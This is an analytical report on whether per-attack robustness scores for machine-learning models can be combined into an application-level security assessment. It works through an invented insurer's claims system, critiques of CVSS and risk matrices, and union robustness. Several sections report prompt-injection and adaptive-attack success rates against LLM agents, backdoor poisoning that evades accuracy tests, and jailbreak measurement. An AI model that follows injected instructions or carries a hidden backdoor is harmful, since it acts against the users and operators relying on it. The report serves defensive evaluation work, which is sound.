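# Whether per-attack robustness measures for machine learning can be combined into an application-level security assessment

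## What robustness measures report and what a security assessment asks

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make these models fail and how to prevent it. Most measurements in the field cover one attack on one model. Researchers run the attack many times under fixed conditions and publish how often or how badly the model failed.

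Companies rarely deploy a model alone. An application, which here means the whole deployed system, usually has several components: one or more models, ordinary software, and people who follow procedures and hold permissions. The person responsible for the application wants to know how likely an attacker is to cause harm through it, and how much harm. Testing a whole application takes time and money, so that person may want to use published robustness figures instead. This report examines whether anyone can calculate the likelihood and amount of harm from those figures.

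### Scores for four kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly. Examples in NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, include printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition and black and white stickers that disguise a road sign. Language models face a similar attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

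Evasion has several scores. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, in a stated test, in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Robust accuracy is the defender's version, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A_\varepsilon(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is an input with correct label $y_i$, and $A_\varepsilon(x_i)$ is the altered input that attack $A$ finds when the change can be no larger than $\varepsilon$. The bracket is 1 if the model labels the altered input correctly and 0 otherwise.

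Robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly before an attack and 72 after it. Its robust accuracy is 72%. But the attack succeeded on 18 of the 90 photographs the model had classified correctly, so a researcher who counts only those 90 would report a success rate of 20%. The name of a measure can also be ambiguous. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) defines 23 measures. Its "adversarial accuracy" is the share of inputs the model gets wrong when the attacker can see inside it, but the share it gets right when the attacker cannot. A score of 80% therefore means that the model got 80% of inputs wrong in the first case and 20% wrong in the second.

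Other researchers measure the smallest change to an input that makes an attack succeed. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) describe a tester who enlarges the alteration until the model's label flips, records how far the input has moved, and averages that distance over many inputs. A certified radius is a distance within which no change to a given input can alter the model's output, although for some methods the proof holds only with high probability. If an input's certified radius is 0.5 and the best known attack succeeds at 1.2, the smallest change that alters the output lies between those distances. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow the gap.

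Poisoning attacks happen during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data or tampers with the model's parameters directly. The usual score is the accuracy lost for a given share of poisoned data. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes plotting a model's performance against the strength of the attack, for instance the number of poisoned samples. This curve works well for measuring attacks meant to ruin the model for everybody, but it can miss a backdoor almost completely. A backdoored model misbehaves only when a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in the input, so its accuracy on ordinary test data may hardly change.

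In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a model and uses the replies to build a copy. The score is agreement, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same output. Xiong and colleagues recount how such attacks on the online services BigML and Amazon Machine Learning reproduced several common types of model almost perfectly. Agreement also depends on which inputs the tester compares, because a copy can match the original on typical inputs and differ on rare ones.

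A membership-inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. Its success is measured by the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of real members the attacker identifies while almost never mistaking an outsider for a member. Accuracy would hide the danger. If an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, correctly names 50 members, wrongly names one outsider, and answers "not a member" for everybody else, the accuracy is 52%, about the same as flipping a coin. Yet the exposure of those 50 people is close to certain. The leak is visible in the true-positive rate, which is 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

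### What each score depends on

Each of these numbers describes a model under an assumed threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and has the resources to do. If any of these assumptions changes, the number may change too. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than send queries and read the replies, with grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, in between. It also distinguishes control over training data from control over the inputs to a trained model.

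Image classifiers are the clearest example of robustness results being recorded separately for each test condition. RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist evasion, keeps separate lists for different datasets and different limits on the attacker's changes. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the list for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, where the attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Another 20 models are on a list for the same images that limits the overall length of the change instead. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the limit per pixel value is 4/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes ten models from the first list, and their robust accuracy ranges from 43.21% to 70.69%. The 70.69% applies to CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to about 3% per pixel value, so it would be a mistake to apply it to photographs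 of dented bumpers, where the attacker can also pick the angle or photograph a different car.

The attack budget matters at least as much. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used cooperating AI agents to search for prompt injections in 100 scenarios. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, the swarm failed in 87 scenarios within 150 queries, but in only 66 with the full budget of at most 320. The result also depended on which model ran the attack. Swarms running on three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, so a tester with only those models would have reported a perfect robustness score at that budget.

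Results in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that no conversion factor can turn a model's score under a weak attack into its score under a strong one. The researchers tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections, most of them found on real websites, and then with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around the defence it faces. In the adaptive attack, a program made up to 64 attempts per task and revised the text after each failure.

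| Target model | Success with the fixed text | Success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |

Sonnet 5 ranks weakest of the three models on the fixed test and strongest on the adaptive test, so multiplying by a constant cannot convert one column of results into the other.

A model has no single attack success rate, because the rate also varies with the setting. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports success rates for one undefended model in three simulated workplaces: 58% in a team-chat application, 19% in banking and 0% in an office workspace.

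Then there is the matter of how testers count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a published attack success rate usually counts the goals that an attacker reached, whatever number of tries each goal took. An earlier study had put harmful requests to the language model Llama 2 7B Chat once each, without any trick, and reported a success rate of 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked up to 50 times per request, with the randomness of the replies turned up, the rate was 0.83. (The two studies used different judges to decide what counted as success, so the comparison is rough.)

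Judges bring errors of their own. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. A buyer would see a safety gap that does not exist.

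Even a correctly counted success may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that the earlier study had classified as forbidden political requests and found that only one clearly broke the provider's policy. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals, counting an attack as successful if the model made one tool call unrelated to the user's request. This is a sensible way to test whether a model keeps to its instructions, but it does not show what an attacker could do with the call.

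### What an assessor needs to know

A security assessment of an application starts with the assets at stake, the attackers who might want them, and the harm those attackers could do. It then estimates how likely and how large each harm would be, to help the owner decide what to do. Risk is the probability of a harm together with its size, for a stated attacker and period. "Fraudsters fool the camera in 20% of attempts" is not yet a statement of risk, because it leaves out the size of the harm and the period. An example that includes both is "This ring of fraudsters will probably take between 50,000 and 100,000 euros next year."

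A security assessor would want to know how many attacks a system faces and how much money is involved, but a robustness benchmark measures neither. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or held up deepfakes and pictures of others. In a later case, US prosecutors described a man who used wigs and fake driving licences to get past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

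Real attackers may also use methods that the benchmark did not test. In another of NIST's cases, a commercial detector of phishing pages passed the images it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, researchers identified 100 that attackers had manipulated, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring. These edits are unlike a carefully optimised shift of 8/255 per pixel value. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, Meyers (2025) concludes more generally that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real adversaries.

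Several researchers have tried to connect robustness measures more closely to security assessment. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that a very damaging but extremely rare change to an input calls for less action than a milder one that occurs regularly. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) splits damage into the probability that an attack succeeds and the probability that it goes undetected. Including detection is progress, because an attack noticed in time may cause no financial loss. But both terms are still probabilities, so an estimate of the loss in euros has to come from another source.

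McCoppin and colleagues go furthest towards the user's side. They set a minimum useful performance $\tau$ for the application and give the model no credit below it. Their example is a machine that reads handwriting to sort mail and that costs more than it saves once its error rate passes 5%. Robustness then becomes an expected value,

$$R_\tau = \int a(\delta)\,\mathbf{1}[a(\delta)\ge\tau]\,p(\delta)\,d\delta,$$

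with $a(\delta)$ the performance under changes of size $\delta$ and $p(\delta)$ the probability of meeting a change of that size. The formula shows exactly where knowledge of the deployment has to enter: in $\tau$ and in $p$. In the absence of such knowledge McCoppin and colleagues suggest treating all sizes up to some maximum as equally likely. For bad weather that is a crude but honest guess. An attacker picks the size that works, so for security the suggestion seems much weaker. Xiong and colleagues recommend what they call a "reasonable-case" analysis, built on realistic assumptions about what the attacker can control, and those assumptions differ from one application to the next.

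In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field and found security practitioners "ill equipped" to analyse applications that contain machine learning. They proposed threat analysis of the whole system, which starts from assets and attackers and works inwards.

### An invented insurer

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the gap. A motor insurer runs an online claims application. A customer uploads a repair invoice and photographs of the damaged car. A damage-photo classifier rates how serious the damage is, and testers fool it in 20% of attempts. A document-forgery checker looks for signs that the invoice is fake, and testers fool it in 10% of attempts. A language model reads the file and drafts a payment. A human must approve payments above 2,000 euros, and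 smaller ones go out automatically.

The insurer's assets include its money and its customers' records. A driver with a real scratch might exaggerate it once. An organised ring might file hundreds of claims, learn from each refusal and keep every claim just under the limit. A competitor might only want to copy the classifier. The insurer might be deciding whether to lower the 2,000-euro limit, and would then want an estimate of its yearly loss to fraud.

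The insurer has two robustness figures, 20% and 10%. It cannot tell from them whether a fraudulent claim must fool both components or only one, how many claims one person can file before somebody notices, or whether the testers were as skilled as the fraud ring. Nobody has measured how often the language model follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, or how often the human reviewer approves a bad payment at the end of the week.

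### The question, and what a rule would need

Let $m_1, \dots, m_k$ be the per-attack robustness measures of an application's components, and let $R$ be the application's risk. The question is whether there is a single function $g$ such that $R = g(m_1, \dots, m_k)$ for every application.

A function gives one output for each set of inputs, so two applications with the same measures but different risks would rule $g$ out. If the insurer raises its approval limit from 2,000 to 20,000 euros, the classifier and the checker don't change, and their measures stay at 20% and 10%. But a fraudulent claim for 15,000 euros, which would previously have gone to a human reviewer, can now be paid automatically. Unless the reviewer never stopped any fraudulent claims, the risk has risen while every input to $g$ has stayed the same.

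So a universal rule of this kind does not exist, and that part of the question is easy. The harder part is what a rule would need besides the numbers, and how often an assessor can get it. An assessor might also settle for less than the exact risk. A trustworthy upper limit would be useful, and so would a correct ranking of two designs. A rule that goes all the way to a figure for risk would need at least these conditions:

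1. Common units. The measures come as shares of attempts, distances in pixel values, points of accuracy, rates of agreement. Before a success rate of 20% and a certified radius of 0.5 can enter one calculation, somebody has to translate both into the same currency, such as the probability of a given harm. Scoring rules that add or average the raw figures skip the translation.

2. A complete list of attacks. An attack that nobody tested has an unknown success rate, and a rule that leaves it out treats that rate as zero. The insurer's list has no entry for prompt injection, although its language model reads documents that strangers upload.

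3. Known dependence between failures. With rates of 20% and 10%, the share of claims that fool both the classifier and the checker could be anything from zero to 10%, depending on whether the same claims defeat both. Dependence can be strong. In the browser tests of Chen and colleagues, 284 of the 1,024 tasks, or 27.7%, fell to the attacker on all seven models. Had the models failed independently, their separate rates would multiply out to about 12%. In fact, of the roughly 314 tasks on which Sonnet 5 gave way, 284 defeated the other six as well.

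4. A known path from failure to harm. Fooling a component has a cost only through what the rest of the application does next. A misjudged photograph might lead to an overpayment of 300 euros, or to nothing if the checker rejects the invoice. The kind of attack matters here too: Chen and colleagues' adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57% of cases when the goal was to corrupt an answer, and in 7.90% when the goal was to change something in the application, such as its files or messages.

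5. Measures that stay fixed when the owner combines defences. Testers usually measure a component by itself, and an owner who then adds a filter in front of it changes the inputs that reach it. Retraining works on the model directly. If the insurer retrains its classifier to withstand evasion, a membership-inference attacker will be querying a different model, and the old figure for leakage describes one that is no longer in service.

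## What adding, weighting or averaging scores assumes

Suppose the insurer keeps its approval limit and changes only how it combines the two checks. In a strict version of the claims application, the software pays a small claim only if both the damage-photo classifier and the document-forgery checker accept it. In a lenient version, meant to avoid wrongly refusing honest customers, the software pays if either one accepts the claim. The classifier's rate stays at 20% and the checker's at 10% in both versions.

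A fraudster has to fool both components to get money from the strict version, but only one to get money from the lenient version. Assume for now that the failures are independent, so that a claim which fools one component is no more likely than any other to fool the second. The share of fraudulent claims that each version pays is then

$$\text{strict: } 0.20\times 0.10 = 0.02 \qquad\qquad \text{lenient: } 1-(1-0.20)(1-0.10)=0.28$$

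Adding the two rates gives 30% for both versions, and averaging them gives 15% for both. Applying the same weights to the rates also gives both versions the same total. No rule whose only inputs are 20% and 10% can return 2% for the strict version and 28% for the lenient one. The versions differ even if the failures are not independent, because however the failures overlap, the lenient version pays at least 20% of fraudulent claims and the strict version pays at most 10%.

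For the lenient version, the sum is a decent estimate. It is two percentage points too high because it counts twice the claims that fool both components. So adding assumes that any single failure is enough to cause the harm and that failures rarely coincide. The estimate gets worse with more components. With ten independent checks that each fail 20% of the time, the sum is 200%, while the chance that at least one fails is 89%.

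Somebody could still choose weights to suit the strict version, since a weight of 1/15 on each rate gives exactly 2%. But if the insurer then installs components that halve both rates, the weighted sum falls to 1% and the true figure to 0.5%. The weights were right for the original pair of rates, and the insurer could find them only because it already knew the true figure was 2%.

### Which numbers can be added

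The insurer's two rates are at least the same kind of number. Dashboards often combine different kinds of quantities by first converting each one to a grade such as low, medium or high.

Grades form an ordinal scale, which gives an order and nothing else. Lecture slides from Colorado State University on security metrics use low, middle and high income as an example. Anyone may replace the labels with numbers, as long as the numbers rise in the same order, and the choice of numbers can decide which total is larger. Take one application with a high and a low risk grade, and another with two medium grades:

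| Numbers for low, medium, high | High + low | Medium + medium |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 6 | 8 |

All three codings preserve the order of the grades. The two applications tie under one coding, and a different application comes out riskier under each of the other two.

On an interval scale, equal differences between scores represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but zero is arbitrary. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example. Averaging daily temperatures makes sense, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Euros, distances and attack success rates are on ratio scales.

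That makes arithmetic on success rates legitimate, but it doesn't determine which arithmetic to use. A success rate is also a ratio scale only for counting successes, and it may be merely ordinal as a measure of harm. For an attacker who can try a thousand times, a rise from 0% to 5% matters far more than a rise from 50% to 55%.

### The argument over vulnerability scores

People in software security have already had this argument about the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer-security response teams, maintains CVSS.

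In CVSS version 3, an analyst describes a flaw by choosing categories for eight properties. One property is how close the attacker must get, and the formula assigns a number to each of its four categories: 0.85 for an attack across a network, 0.62 from an adjacent network, 0.55 with local access and 0.20 with physical access. The categories are ordinal, but the numbers make the step from "network" to "adjacent" more than three times as large as the step from "adjacent" to "local". The specification doesn't explain why, or why the formula raises one term to the 15th power. The first version raised similar doubts. Shostack + Friends Blog's *More on CVSS* (2005) quotes the security engineer Eric Rescorla, who guessed from round weights such as 0.25 and 0.5 that the designers had picked them by hand.

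*Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2021) objects to converting ordered categories into numbers that the CVSS formula then treats as ratio data. It compares this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

Spring then co-wrote a partial defence, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked twelve members of the group that maintains CVSS to compare 66 common types of vulnerability, two at a time, without relying on existing scores. A voting procedure merged the answers into one ranking. The formula's scores were very close to scores that fit the ranking perfectly, differing by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Mell and colleagues agreed with the critics that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases. They argued that it is acceptable if people use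 the result only to rank vulnerabilities, because only the order then has to be right.

That seems a fair defence of a narrow use, but the study tested whether the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions and did not compare the scores with attacks or losses. The opinions also varied. Two experts disagreed on 22.5% of pairs on average, and one expert who repeated the exercise contradicted the earlier answers on 27.9%. Scores fit only for ranking cannot be added together, so the defence does not support totalling severity scores across an application.

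Version 4.0, released in November 2023, mostly abandons the old arithmetic. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the new procedure. The designers sorted about 15 million possible descriptions of a vulnerability into 270 groups and asked experts which of two groups was more severe. They turned the answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which ranks chess players from the results of their games. Only then did they assign scores from 0 to 10 along the ranking. The order now comes first and the numbers follow from it, which answers a good part of the criticism. (Some averaging of ranks survives. Five members each marked where "high" should end and "critical" begin, and the designers took the mean position.)

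The new procedure still doesn't turn severity into risk. FIRST says the base score, which describes only the flaw, measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. It considers a fuller score, which adds information about current threats and the user's own systems, much closer to risk.

Adding information about the threat and the environment can change severity ratings considerably. Art Manion, a CVSS contributor at CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities, gives figures in his slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017). Of the vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had scored under CVSS version 2, 47% rated high on the base score. After analysts had added the threat and the environment, 8% rated high and 62% rated low. The choice of formula matters too. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, had a base score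 of 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3.

Some of the critics would not calculate a total score. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* proposes that organisations go straight from qualitative facts to a decision, such as whether to patch now or later. It recommends numbers only where data exist and the people involved agree on how to measure. CERT/CC's software nonetheless uses the groups from version 4.0, modelling them as decision tables and leaving out the numerical scores.

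### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix to combine grades. The matrix is a grid with probability on one axis and impact on the other, and each cell has a colour, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. If risk means probability times impact, assigning a colour amounts to roughly multiplying the two grades, and the colours can put risks in the wrong order.

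*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild events are common. One example is a two-by-two matrix that divides both axes at 0.5, applied to hazards whose probability is always 0.75 minus their impact. A hazard with impact 0.70 and probability 0.05 has a risk of 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium because its impact is high. A hazard with 0.375 on both axes has a risk of 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

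A finer grid or better colours reduce the problem without removing it. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Points of equal risk lie on a curve, because halving the probability and doubling the impact leaves the product unchanged, but the cells are rectangles, so their edges can't follow that curve. Cox asked for three modest properties: every red risk should exceed every green one, a rising risk should pass through yellow between green and red, and equal risks should get equal colours at the two extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix satisfies all three, with the left column and bottom row green, the top right cell red and the rest yellow. Even then, an event with probability 0.30 and the maximum impact of 1 has a risk of 0.30 and is green, while an event with 0.34 on both axes has a risk of 0.12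 and is yellow.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested whether this happens in practice, using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated, the condition that worried Cox, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right categories. It rated some smaller risks above larger ones only when the researchers added data points generated from the fitted trend. They concluded that users should keep the method, but use it to inform decisions rather than determine them.

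In the same study, however, the "low" category covered risks from 0.003 to 3, so an assessor who counts low grades could be counting risks that differ by a factor of a thousand. Vatanpour and colleagues also cite the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which lists as a limitation that users cannot aggregate the risks in a matrix, since no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further, concluding that assessors should switch to ratio scales and probability distributions.

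### Weights and reversals of rank

Robustness researchers can avoid grades because their scores are often already proportions. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) defines robustness as a model's usefulness under attack divided by its usefulness without one. To find the most robust model overall, it suggests averaging this ratio across attacks, perhaps weighted by each attack's importance or likelihood.

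Dividing performance under attack by normal performance affects how models rank, even before any scores are combined. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% under attack scores 0.90, while one that falls from 95% to 76% scores 0.80, even though the second is much more accurate under attack.

The weights can also affect the order. Suppose the insurer is choosing between two damage-photo classifiers, and testers have measured the share of attacks that each withstands. Model A withstands 0.90 of the attacks with digitally edited photographs and 0.50 of those with staged damage. Model B withstands 0.70 and 0.65.

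| Weight on edited / staged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.660 | 0.670 |

Moving a tenth of the weight reverses the ranking, although neither model has changed. The models tie when edited photographs have a weight of 3/7, or about 43%. The insurer might find that figure more useful than either average, because it can ask whether edited photographs make up more than 43% of the attacks it expects. If one model had been better against both attacks, it would have ranked first under any positive weights, and the insurer would not have needed to choose them.

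People often just pick the weights, and the result can be highly subjective, as Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out. Better sources for the weights exist, but each needs information that robustness tests don't supply.

The insurer could set the weights by counting past attacks. If 300 of last year's 1,000 known frauds used edited photographs, that attack would get a weight of 0.3. This figure omits the frauds that nobody caught, and it reflects attackers who faced last year's classifier. The insurer could also multiply each attack's frequency by its average loss, which would turn the weighted sum into expected losses in euros. Most of the information in the calculation would then come from claims data rather than from the robustness scores.

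An assessor could instead fit the weights to outcomes, as a bank fits a credit score to repayment records. Simple linear formulas can work well when they have been checked against outcomes. But the fit needs many comparable applications with known robustness scores and losses, and it will carry over only to applications built in the same way. The designers of CVSS fitted their formula to expert opinion, which is easier to collect than data on losses but is weaker evidence.

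Finally, the insurer could state how many points of robustness against edited photographs it would give up for one more point against staged damage. Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis, gives methods for asking about such preferences. A weighted sum represents them only if the value of improving one score doesn't depend on the level of the others. Neither version of the claims application meets this condition. A better photo classifier prevents no losses in the strict version if the forgery checker stops every fraudulent claim, or in the lenient version if the forgery checker stops none.

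### Attackers who choose

A weighted average also assumes that the weights are fixed. The Software Engineering Institute gives a formula for deciding whether a defence is worth having. If $q$ is the probability that an attacker has altered an input, the defence's benefit on altered inputs must exceed the loss it causes on ordinary inputs multiplied by $(1-q)/q$. With $q$ at 1%, the benefit must be more than 99 times the loss. But $q$ is fixed in this formula, and a fraud ring that finds a weakness will exploit it again, which can raise $q$.

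The same goes for the choice of method. If attackers use edited photographs and staged damage equally often, 30% of attacks on model A succeed and 32.5% of those on model B, so A is slightly better. A ring that knows both success rates will use staged damage every time. It then succeeds in 50% of attempts against A and 35% against B. In effect the attacker sets the weights. If $s_j$ is the success rate of attack $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are non-negative and add up to 1, then

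$$\max_{w}\sum_j w_j s_j=\max_j s_j .$$

The attacker's best weighting puts everything on the attack that works best, so the defender should look at the weakest score.

Real attackers fall between these cases, and the insurer doesn't need to know exactly where. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of them choose the better method and the rest split evenly between the two. Model A then loses in $0.30+0.20\lambda$ of attacks and model B in $0.325+0.025\lambda$. These rates are equal at $\lambda=1/7$, so if more than one attacker in seven chooses the better method, B is the safer model, even though A has the better average.

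The rule "look at the weakest score" can also mislead, because attackers care about profit and the method with the highest success rate may be expensive. Suppose a paid claim brings in 1,000 euros. Staging damage to a car costs 600 euros and works half the time, so the fraudster loses 100 euros per attempt on average. Editing a photograph costs 5 euros and works 10% of the time, for an average profit of 95 euros. Photo editing is therefore the greater threat, despite its lower success rate. The rule also applies only if the attacker can choose one way in. In the strict version of the claims application, the fraudster has to beat both checks, and the stronger check limits the success rate to 10%.

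The average is still accurate when nobody is choosing conditions to exploit the classifier's weak point. Rain, dirty lenses and heavy image compression occur regardless of where the classifier is weak, and the insurer can estimate how often each occurs. If 70% of poor photographs are blurred and 30% are dark, a 70/30 average of the error rates is the error rate the insurer will see on poor photographs. Some attackers don't respond to this insurer's defences either, such as a criminal who buys a kit and sends the same forged invoice to fifty insurers. An average that includes such attacks stays accurate only until the kit's maker updates the kit.

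### Where composite scores help

A composite score can still show whether a new release has become weaker, if the insurer keeps the application's design, the test set and the weights fixed. A drop from 0.70 to 0.60 is a good reason to investigate, even though the absolute level may mean little. The individual scores have to stay on file, because one can fall while another rises, leaving the composite unchanged. If a classifier's scores go from 0.90 and 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.70, its average stays at 0.70 while the best attack's success rate falls from 50% to 30%. The average would also stay at 0.70 if the change were reversed and that success rate rose from 30% to 50%.

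Setting priorities is the other good use. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that organisations disclosed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026. No security team can analyse each one in depth, but a crude ranking helps a team decide where to start. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a mailing-list discussion of the Carnegie Mellon criticism, Smelkovs (2019) defended the scoring system because it has helped companies separate emergencies from repairs that can wait for the next routine update. Julian Talbot (2018) makes a similar case for risk matrices, adding that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating.

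A mistake in a queue also does less harm than a mistake in a risk estimate. If a composite score puts the wrong component at the top of the insurer's list, an engineer loses a few days and moves on to the next component. Abdullahi recommends that teams also consider whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, how exposed the affected system is, and what a breach would cost the business. An insurer with forty components could rank them by composite score and then ask those questions about the top five.

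## Combining several attacks on one model

A fraud ring that always uses the method with the highest success rate misses claims on which another method would succeed. The insurer's damage-photo classifier may misclassify one car when the photograph is edited but not when the damage is staged, and do the reverse for another car. If the ring has a copy of the classifier, it can try both methods on each claim before filing and use whichever works.

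Union robustness measures how a model performs against such an attacker. It is the share of inputs on which the model withstands every attack in a set. To compute it, testers run every attack on every test input and count an input as safe only if the model still classifies it correctly each time:

$$U=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A_j(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_k$ are the attacks. The minimum is 1 if they all fail on input $x_i$ and 0 if any of them succeeds.

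### Why success rates are not enough

Suppose testers try two attacks on 100 photographs, all of which the classifier rates correctly before anyone interferes with them. Editing fools it on 20 of them and staging on 30. The number that fall to at least one attack depends on the overlap:

| Photographs that both attacks fool | Photographs that at least one fools | Union robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the most possible) | 30 | 70% |
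| 6 (if failures are independent) | 44 | 56% |
| 0 | 50 | 50% |

The average of the two success rates, 25%, is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks one of the two methods with equal probability for each photograph. An attacker who can try both methods on each photograph succeeds on at least 30% of them.

For any number of attacks with success rates $s_j$, the share of inputs that at least one attack fools lies between these limits:

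$$\max_j s_j \;\le\; 1-U \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\sum_j s_j\Big)$$

The lower limit is reached when the weaker attacks succeed only on inputs where the strongest attack also succeeds. The upper limit is reached when no two attacks succeed on the same input, as long as the rates add up to no more than 100%. *S2O* (2026), a study of ways to train robust models, gives the same lower limit in terms of accuracy: union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single kind of attack.

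These limits are often too wide to help a buyer. Of the two damage-photo classifiers from the discussion of weights, model A is fooled by edited photographs 10% of the time and by staged damage 50% of the time, while the rates for model B are 30% and 35%. B is safer against an attacker who must use one method for every claim. If the attacker can choose the method for each claim, A fails on between 50% and 60% of claims and B on between 35% and 65%, so either could be the safer model.

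Testers can show which attacks succeed on the same inputs by publishing a table of results with one row for each input and one column for each attack. They should already have these results, because they needed them to calculate the success rates. Somebody else can then add a column for a new attack without repeating the old ones, which is impossible with a list of percentages. The attacks have to use the same inputs, because nobody can work out the overlap if one laboratory tests editing on its own photographs and another tests staging on different ones.

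### Training and testing against several kinds of change

Many published unions come from image classification, where researchers limit the attacker's changes in several ways. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value, so the attacker can shift every pixel slightly. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the changes' absolute values, which allows a few large changes. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

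The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model as it learns and train it on the altered images. A model trained against one kind of change may remain vulnerable to others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh studied the trade-offs of defending one model against several kinds at once, both in theory and in experiments. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), by Maini, Wong and Kolter, used MSD, a method that generates changes of each kind and trains on the strongest. Maini, Wong and Kolter also caution that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from new random starting points, and that restarts might have lowered their robust accuracies. Each restart adds a column to the table of inputs and attacks.

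MSD is still used as a baseline. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares it with ERMC, which selects one model from a path between models trained against different kinds of change, and with its own new method. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The average is the unweighted mean of the three scores before it.

| Training method | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Average | Union |
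|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERMC | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 44.4% | 37.52% |
| MSD | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 50.0% | 35.84% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 54.6% | 39.65% |

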